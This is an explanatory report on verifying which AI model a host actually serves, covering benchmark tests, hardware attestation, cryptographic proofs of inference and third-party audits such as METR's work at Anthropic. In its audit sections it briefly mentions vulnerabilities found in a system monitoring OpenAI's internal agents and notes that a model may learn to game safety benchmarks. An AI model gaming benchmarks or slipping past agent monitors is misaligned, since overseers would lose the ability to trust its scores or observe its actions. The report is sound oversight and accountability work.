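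The causes of low scores that Artificial Analysis identified in August were mostly output limits and software. Some endpoints cut GLM-5.2 off before it finished reasoning, and they scored half the reference score or less on the hard questions. On some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, differences in handling tool calls reduced the score from 37 per cent to 22 per cent. In both cases, the customer gets worse answers even though the host may have the right weights.

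Artificial Analysis earns money from subscriptions, at $417 a month per user for small organisations, and from larger contracts that can include custom benchmarking. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that hosts cannot pay for results, changes to the method or a listing. That is the right rule, but Artificial Analysis sells to companies throughout the industry, so a host it grades could also be a customer. The published settings are a better safeguard than the promise because a host that disputes its score can run the same reference.

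### How long a pass lasts

Published tests have led to repairs. In the clearest case, a maker's public test exposed faults in vLLM that the maker and the engineer then fixed for every host using the software. The narrowing gap for gpt-oss-120b is weaker evidence, because hosts would probably have fixed many of the faults behind it anyway.

A host that has fixed its faults can still do badly on a later test. In November 2025 every tool call from Fireworks's Kimi endpoints was well formed. The following July, according to Moustafa, Fireworks scored 46 per cent on OpenRouter's airline test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 30 points behind. Artificial Analysis therefore dates each result and describes its results as snapshots. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price lists, but these are worth very little unless they give the date, the method and the tester's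 name.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use the maker's own API where they can. Otherwise, they recommend testing the endpoint before starting, repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and publishing the endpoint's address, the dates and the raw answers. The hospital could do the same at little cost. It may have to, because Artificial Analysis chooses widely used models with many hosts and might never include a specialised medical model like Alder-70B in its index.

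## Asking for proof from the hardware

Even if the hospital repeats its test every week, it learns only how the endpoint answered that week's questions, and a host that recognises the test can still cheat on everything else. Recent processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can run a program in a sealed part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a report, called an attestation, on the software they loaded there. If the attestation covers the weights, the hospital can check what its host is running without studying the answers.

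### Six steps before the first letter

Suppose the hospital rents Alder-70B from a host with suitable machines. Attestation works like this:

1. The host starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) inside the sealed environment. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's own operating system never holds. The host can switch the machine off, but it can't read or alter what is happening inside.
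2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system, the first files it loads and its start-up options. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The graphics processors start in a sealed mode of their own, encrypt their traffic with the main processor and issue a separate report.
4. A program inside the environment creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one there.
5. The hospital's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurements and the public key, which prevents the host from reusing an old report.
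6. The hospital's software checks that the signature leads back to the chipmaker, compares the measurements with published values, and sends its notes only over a connection encrypted to that public key.

The sixth step ensures that every request reaches the measured software, so the host can't show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The host also can't send one request in ten to a cheaper model, a substitution that most of the statistical tests failed to detect, unless the measured software itself does so.

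The published values are useful only if somebody knows what software they represent. The host therefore has to release its serving software's source code so that outsiders can read it, build it and get the same measurements.

Ristea and Mavroudis see attestation as one way to make a model's name stable, because any change to the measured configuration, even a harmless one, produces a different report. A host that updates its software every week has to publish new measurements every week, and someone has to look at what changed. This is still better than OpenAI's fingerprints, whose meaning OpenAI never fully explained.

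### Weights that arrive after the measurement

The second step leaves a gap because the report describes the machine at launch, before it loads a large model's weights from disk. Tinfoil (2026), a host that sells attested access to models, explains that ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights. A serving program that loads whatever is in a certain folder would pass the check whether that was Alder-70B at 16 bits, a 4-bit copy or another company's model.

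The remedy is to put the expected hash of the weights into the part the processor measures, along with code that rejects any other weights. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, does this with a Merkle tree, which summarises a large amount of data in one short value. For Alder-70B, it would split the 140 gigabytes into about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hash each block. It would then hash those hashes in groups of 128 and repeat the process on the results until a single 32-byte value, the root hash, remained.

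The root hash goes into the machine's start-up options, so the attestation covers it. Whenever the serving software reads a block of weights, the operating system computes five hashes, from that block up to the root, and returns an error if the result doesn't match the root hash. Modelwrap checks every read because the host controls the disk and could swap the files after a single check at the start.

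To check the root hash, the hospital has to run Tinfoil's open-source tool on the same Hugging Face commit and compare the results. It can't compare the root hash directly with Alder Labs's manifest, because the root hash describes a whole disk image and the manifest lists separate files. Running the tool took Tinfoil just over four minutes for a 183-gigabyte model. Checking every block makes a model take about 80 per cent longer to load from a fast drive, but doesn't affect its speed afterwards.

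Even with the right weights on the disk, a program may alter them or not use them. Some serving software can round weights to fewer bits while loading them, and a program can pass a request on to another machine. The hospital would learn of either only if someone read the measured code and settings. On security, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* likewise notes that an approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't establish that it is safe.

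### What the sealed environment costs

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues timed a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 processor, with and without the sealed environment.

| | Requests at once | Unsealed | Sealed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.23% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.18% |
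| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −2.88% |

The last row matters most to hosts, because they serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The extra delays are only 6 and 11 milliseconds, too short for anyone waiting for a discharge letter to notice.

That model was small and ran on a single processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much larger ones on NVIDIA's newer B200 processors. They work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they changed only the sealed mode between paired runs and give their settings. Sealed mode reduced the throughput of a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5 per cent on four processors and about 3 per cent on eight.

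With unsuitable software settings, though, a model with 8 billion weights lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput on one processor. Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting the channel that carries instructions from the main processor to the graphics processor, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In one test the software sent about 185 instructions for every round of tokens, which added some 2.2 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Software that bundles the instructions avoids nearly all of this delay. Encryption also slows the traffic between graphics processors by roughly 10 per cent. No setting removes that slowdown, which is why eight processors lost more throughput than four did.

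The low figures are also for long answers. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens each, which is closer to the length of a short discharge letter, the model lost 7.4 per cent on eight processors. With 256-token answers to longer prompts, it lost 14.4 per cent. Asad and Grunseid put the error of such single runs at about 2 percentage points. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the sealed machine takes.

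A host could probably pass on a cost of this size without losing many customers. When Gao and colleagues tested endpoints in 2024, hosts could still say that proof was too expensive. That excuse is now weak for hosts with recent hardware, although they still have to set up the software properly and keep publishing measurements.

### Private, but which model?

Companies mostly sell attested services as a way to protect privacy. Proof of privacy shows that the measured software doesn't store or pass on what the user sends, while proof of identity shows which weights produced the answer. The hospital needs both, because a program could keep patients' notes secret while drafting letters with the wrong model, or it could verify the hash of Alder-70B and then copy every note into a log.

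Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known service of the private kind. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes measurements of its server software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears there. Apple designed this to show that nobody, including its own staff, can read the data. Users don't request a particular model by name, so the log does little to solve the hospital's problem.

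NVIDIA runs a service that checks the reports from its graphics processors. A good result means the chip is genuine and has approved firmware, the basic software built into it. The result doesn't identify the model in the chip's memory.

An outside check of Venice, a company that offers encrypted AI chats, shows how narrow an attestation can be. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) verified the chain of signatures as far as the second machine that handled a request, but the measurements did not cover the serving software or the model's weights. The first machine also assembled part of its program at start-up, rather than running a fixed version that anyone could compare with a published hash. If the check on the second machine failed, Venice recorded the failure but did not necessarily stop the request. The article still considers this attestation considerably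 better than an ordinary promise of privacy, which seems right, but a customer could not have used it to find out which model answered.

Cohere, a Canadian company that makes its own models, offers attestation with Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, customers can confirm before sending any data that the environment is genuine and runs exactly the code they expect. A Cohere program on the customer's side does the checking on AMD machines, and an Intel service does it on Intel machines. Unless customers write their own verifier, they therefore rely on Cohere or Intel to check a system that the same company helped supply.

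Cohere's app also displays a green shield for each attested model. Cohere warns that the shield is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's connection. Cohere is right to warn customers, and the same caution applies to every badge of this kind. Chutes, another host, similarly says on its *Private inference* page that a report in the right format is not a verified attestation until software has checked its signatures.

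Tinfoil's service comes closest of these to what the hospital wants, because anyone can recompute the root hash of a public model. Tinfoil says it knows of no other host that offers such a strong guarantee. This is advertising, but it fits what the other companies describe.

The largest makers of closed models don't appear to offer their customers anything equivalent. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that people using a model today cannot check that the answers come from the one its developer names. That claim is fair for Anthropic's own customers but too broad for Tinfoil's. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* is about how sealed environments could keep AI models and data confidential, not how they could prove to users which model they have reached.

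Makers have a selfish reason to adopt attestation, because it lets them place secret weights on somebody else's machines. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The maker encrypts the weights and signs a list of approved software measurements, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine whose attestation matches the list. In a small demonstration with simulated hardware reports and no real weights, the service released a key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version. If makers start to require attestation from hosts, showing the same reports to customers would take little extra work.

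### A receipt for each letter

An attested connection is evidence only for the party at the other end. Suppose a wrong dose harms a patient, and two years later a court asks which model drafted the letter. The hospital can say that its software checked the host's attestation that day, but it may be unable to prove this.

IETF's *AIR v1* (2026) is a draft standard under which the program inside the sealed environment signs a receipt for each answer. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request and the answer, along with a link to the attestation. The hospital could file the receipt with the letter, and anyone who later doubted the letter could compare the hashes without having to trust the hospital's records.

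*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, in which the signature on each answer can be traced back through the deployment and the weights to a signed statement about the training data. That statement could be false even though it is signed. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its answers this way, and the draft expired in October. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, and the IETF has not yet endorsed either proposal.

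### Trusting the chipmaker instead of the host

Attestation shifts trust from the host to the chipmaker, because it depends on the chipmaker's signing keys and on the sealed environment working as designed. This is better for the hospital, since Intel gains nothing when a small host saves money by running a 4-bit copy. A government checking a foreign company's models on foreign chips may be less comfortable trusting the chipmaker.

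Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Apple is close to that position because it designs both the chips and the software they measure. Its public log helps, but Apple controls the signing keys. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that physical access to a machine can be enough to undermine its attestation. Hosts, or the data centres they rent from, have that access.

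The host also has to cooperate. A host with something to hide can decline to offer attestation, and the hospital must then return to testing answers. For now, a refusal is weak evidence that a host is hiding something, because most honest hosts don't offer attestation either. It would be much stronger evidence if attestation were common.

### Proof without special chips

A host can also prove its answers with mathematics alone. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the host to them much as a hash would. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, even years later. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

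An old trick makes it possible to check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The host claims that A × B has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies B by r, which gives (17, 23). Multiplying A by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying the host's result by r should also give (63, 143), but it gives (63, 145), so that result is wrong. For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 512 billion multiplications and the check takes 192 million.

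The host must not know r beforehand. If it did, it could claim (45, 49) as the second row, which gives 45 + 98 = 143 and passes. Proof systems therefore make the host commit to the whole calculation and then derive the random numbers from that commitment. They also extend the idea to steps that aren't matrix multiplications and to checkers who don't have the matrices.

Proofs take little computation to check but a lot to make. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, using the zkLLM system, and an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A single proof can cover a whole finished text, so 18 days was probably far too pessimistic even then.

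Proofs have since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, as reported by the developers of recent systems. For the two systems whose developers also reported how long the model takes to run without a proof, adding one made it about 10 to 1,000 times slower.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the newest systems and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which appeared the same month. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives newer measurements of zkLLM.

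| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model proved | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving time | 388 s for one run | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Both are very slow compared with a sealed environment, which adds only a few per cent to the computing time, but they cost little money. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens with Sable at 6.4 cents.

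If time and cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for Alder-70B would take a little over three minutes and cost about 14 cents. The hospital could ask for proofs of only a few letters, picked at random after it received them. If the host had used another model for one letter in ten, 30 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the substitution and would cost about $4.

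### The model that the proof is about

Sable and FlashProve both require the host to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, in place of the original. Proofs need a calculation that always gives the same result, but ordinary serving software rounds its results at every step, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the software handles at once.

The whole-number version behaves a little differently from the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of the Qwen2.5 model ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3 per cent of positions. Its versions of newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the top-ranked token differed at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. The hospital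 should treat the whole-number version like any other quantized copy and repeat its 500-letter test.

The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a stretch of text, so it exposes a substitute model only if the substitute would have chosen a different token. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but it doesn't check the random choices or detect whether the host cut the reply short. Solberg, who built Sable, acknowledges that FlashProve's proofs are much smaller, hide the weights and cover a far larger model.

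Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models such as Alder-70B. FlashProve suits closed models better, though Anthropic's prototype used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than Claude.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes doing without the whole-number version. The proof would allow for the rounding in each operation, so a company could keep its existing serving software. It would also cover hidden system prompts and the amount of reasoning the customer paid for, without revealing either. Song, an independent researcher, reports that checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but that making one takes much more computation.

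*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes less computation but gives weaker evidence. The host commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. This is tens of thousands of times faster than zkLLM. But the method's security depends on an assumption, supported by experiments, that different calculations leave distinguishable results along such a path, whereas the security of a full proof depends on cryptography.

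### What the hash of a secret model is worth

The hospital can match the hash in an attestation or a proof to the Alder-70B files it has downloaded and tested. It can't do this for a closed model, because nobody outside the company has seen the weights. Cai and colleagues suggest that customers of a closed model can at least check that its name always comes with the same hash.

With that alone, users would have seen the hash change when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and change back when it withdrew the update. A hospital that tested a closed model on 4 May could confirm in December that it was still being served the same weights.

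A hash that stays the same doesn't show what the weights are. If a company had sold a small model under the name of a large one from the first day, the hash would match every time. The hash also doesn't connect the model to the scores on its model card. To make that connection, an auditor or someone else the customer trusts has to examine the model with that hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside a sealed environment, so that the maker can keep its weights secret and later users can confirm that they are using the model that was tested.

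## Relying on a third-party audit

With a published hash, the hospital can confirm that its host is running the model an auditor examined, but it still has to decide how much to trust the audit. An auditor may have access to things that no customer will, such as a closed model's weights, a company's internal test results and the people who produced them. But the hospital can't watch the auditor, so it has to find out what question the auditor asked, what the company let the auditor see and who paid for the audit.

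### Four steps to a finding

Suppose an auditor examines Alder-70B for a group of hospitals. The work goes like this:

1. The auditor and the hospitals agree the question. "Is Alder-70B safe?" is too vague to test. "How often does it write a wrong dose in a discharge letter?" is specific enough.
2. The auditor gets access, which may mean an ordinary endpoint, the weights, or Alder Labs's records and staff.
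3. The auditor tests the model or checks the records.
4. The auditor reports what it found, how it worked and what it could not examine.

A company that wants a good result can influence each step of an audit without lying. It can suggest a question that avoids the model's weak points, limit access to a few days, supply its own test results in place of new ones, or ask for changes to the text. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The warning is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits.

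Even a careful test leaves some doubt. Suppose the auditor checks 500 letters and finds no wrong doses. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent. A hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year could still send up to 120 with a wrong dose. If the auditor checked 5,000 letters and found none, that limit would fall to about 12.

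### Models and companies

The audit of Alder-70B concerns a model's properties. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, did similar work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, assessing how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. The result was closer to an outside review of Anthropic's evidence than to a new examination of the model, and METR described it as preliminary.

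An audit of a company's procedures checks whether the staff do what the company promises. It might cover who can copy the weights, or whether anyone would notice an AI agent misbehaving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on one such audit. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

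An audit of a company's procedures and records doesn't show whether its model is good, since even a company with excellent procedures can release a model that misreads doses. The hospital mostly needs an audit of the model itself for Alder-70B, and an audit of procedures and records for its host. Statistical tests often miss an 8-bit copy, but an auditor who could read the host's deployment records would see which files the staff had loaded and when they changed them.

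Some auditors combine a review of a company's controls with technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and a company called AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, a common controls audit, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest piece of work on Anthropic concerned the company as a whole. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible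 cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a passage from the assessment that also mentions forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for internal ones. An earlier estimate had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and including the scores of Anthropic's recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone with access only to released models could not have made that correction.

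METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results in one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

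These figures support "faster" much better than they support "twice as fast". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) nevertheless summarizes the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without giving the range or saying that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

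METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

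According to Bot Mutiny, a table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival could learn a good deal from such figures. But Anthropic also has an interest in how the finding looks, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary. METR does at least warn readers that the conclusion rests on more than the printed evidence.

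The redactions also make disagreements hard to settle. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent figure. Once AI made researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the credit belongs to that. The argument uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

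(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If the company doubles both labour and computing power for experiments, progress doubles. If it doubles only labour, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so labour alone accounts for less than half of the speedup. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 per cent. Whether that estimate is right depends on how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments. METR saw internal figures on computing power, but readers of the public version can't use them to decide between the two estimates.

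METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is a worse loss than a redaction, because at least one outsider has seen redacted evidence. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

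The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a good deal within ten weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms that Anthropic and METR had agreed on before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
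|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic's scores and answers, an interview, ten business days of API access | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions. They still had to tell readers about the veto, because readers can't otherwise distinguish a company that never objects from one that blocks every unwelcome review.

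Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newer arrangement as "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see unpublished material and share their reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable arrangement for readers who trust METR, but much less useful to those who don't.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

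METR also compared its evidence with what Anthropic had already told the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the dangers its models might pose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible to it.

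METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with that indicator but still misleading. The evidence was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader might well have imagined 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

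In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds that the report understated the acceleration of R&D, and thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could reach these conclusions only because it had read the private version of the report.

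METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic's position changed within days of the November assessment. That week the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. The timing doesn't show that METR's work caused the change, since Anthropic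 already had the data.

### Which version did the auditor test?

An audit may not cover the model a buyer gets. The report describes the model the auditor examined, and the maker may release a different one, sometimes for a good reason such as fixing a fault the auditor found. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the more capable Mythos Preview. A customer who had heard only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's models could easily have assumed that the review covered Mythos Preview.

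The contents page of Anthropic's August report mentions "Mythos 5 and Model 2". Internal names like "Model 2" are reasonable while a model is unreleased. But a bound claim needs a stable reference to a specific model, and a customer can't tell from the name "Model 2" alone which product, if any, that model became.

A maker and an auditor could connect a report to a particular model like this:

1. The maker freezes the version it intends to release and lists its weights, chat template, system prompt and filters in a signed manifest.
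2. The auditor computes the hashes from the files it is about to test. If the weights are secret, it runs the tests in a sealed environment whose attestation contains the hashes.
3. The auditor prints the hashes, the test settings and the dates in its report, and signs the report.
4. The host supplies an attestation containing the same hashes.
5. The hospital's software compares the two and raises an alarm if they differ.

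The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If the maker emails a hash to an auditor who tests the model through an API, the hash may belong to different files from the ones the API serves. An auditor with ordinary API access, such as METR had for Mythos 5.1, can't check this by computing the hash independently.

Strict matching would be a nuisance if every small change invalidated the whole report. The auditor can reduce this problem by listing separate hashes for the weights and for the parts around them. If Alder Labs later adds a filter against abusive requests, the result on wrong doses probably still holds, but refusals must be tested again. The auditor should decide which findings still hold, because the maker would be tempted to keep them all.

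The report on an audit of procedures can specify the period it covers and the exact versions of the company's rules, since there are no weights to hash. Readers still have to allow for changes since then. If a model was updated as often as GPT-4o was in its first year, an annual audit might have covered only one of six versions.

### What Illinois and the White House require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The requirement would not cover Alder Labs if it is a small company, or a host that only runs other people's models.

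The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

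The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed some in December:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor, hired but not necessarily at work |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
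| 31 January 2027 | Internal minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A board committee meeting on compliance, as a goal only |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order is also odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards the auditors would check.

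Desai, whose company would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, correctly points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed the controls under review.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper objection that an auditor needs a clear claim to check, and AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that others can argue over it and develop standards. This is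 persuasive for the risk of losing control, but it doesn't apply to every audit, because some questions, such as whether a host is running the files it names, are already well defined.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An audit is itself a credence good. The hospital can't easily tell a thorough audit from a lazy one, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year randomised experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

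Gujarat required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked its own auditor and paid the bill. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
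- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward a good report.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers that would pass. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

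Some firms audited plants in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so incompetence can't explain most of the false readings. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but the repeat measurements were probably important. If an auditor faked ten readings, there was an 89 per cent chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

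### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The comparison depends heavily on what the auditor is examining.

| | Plants in Gujarat | Large AI developers | Hosts of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor measures | Pollution against a legal limit | Risks with few settled measures | Answers against a trusted copy |
| Can someone repeat it? | Yes, with another sample | Only if the company allows it | Yes, often for a few dollars |
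| How many to audit | Hundreds | About six | Dozens |
| Can the company refuse? | No, the law requires an audit | Mostly yes, for now | Hardly, because the auditor can buy access |

The design fits hosts well. A regulator could assign testers at random, pay them from a levy on hosts and repeat a fifth of their tests. The testers could pose as ordinary customers, so a host would have trouble preparing for them.

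Paying auditors from a central fund works less well for large developers, because they also control auditors' access. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A Gujarat plant could punish an honest auditor by hiring a different one the next year, and a developer can do much the same by ending access. A central fund would not remove this pressure unless the auditor also had a right of access.

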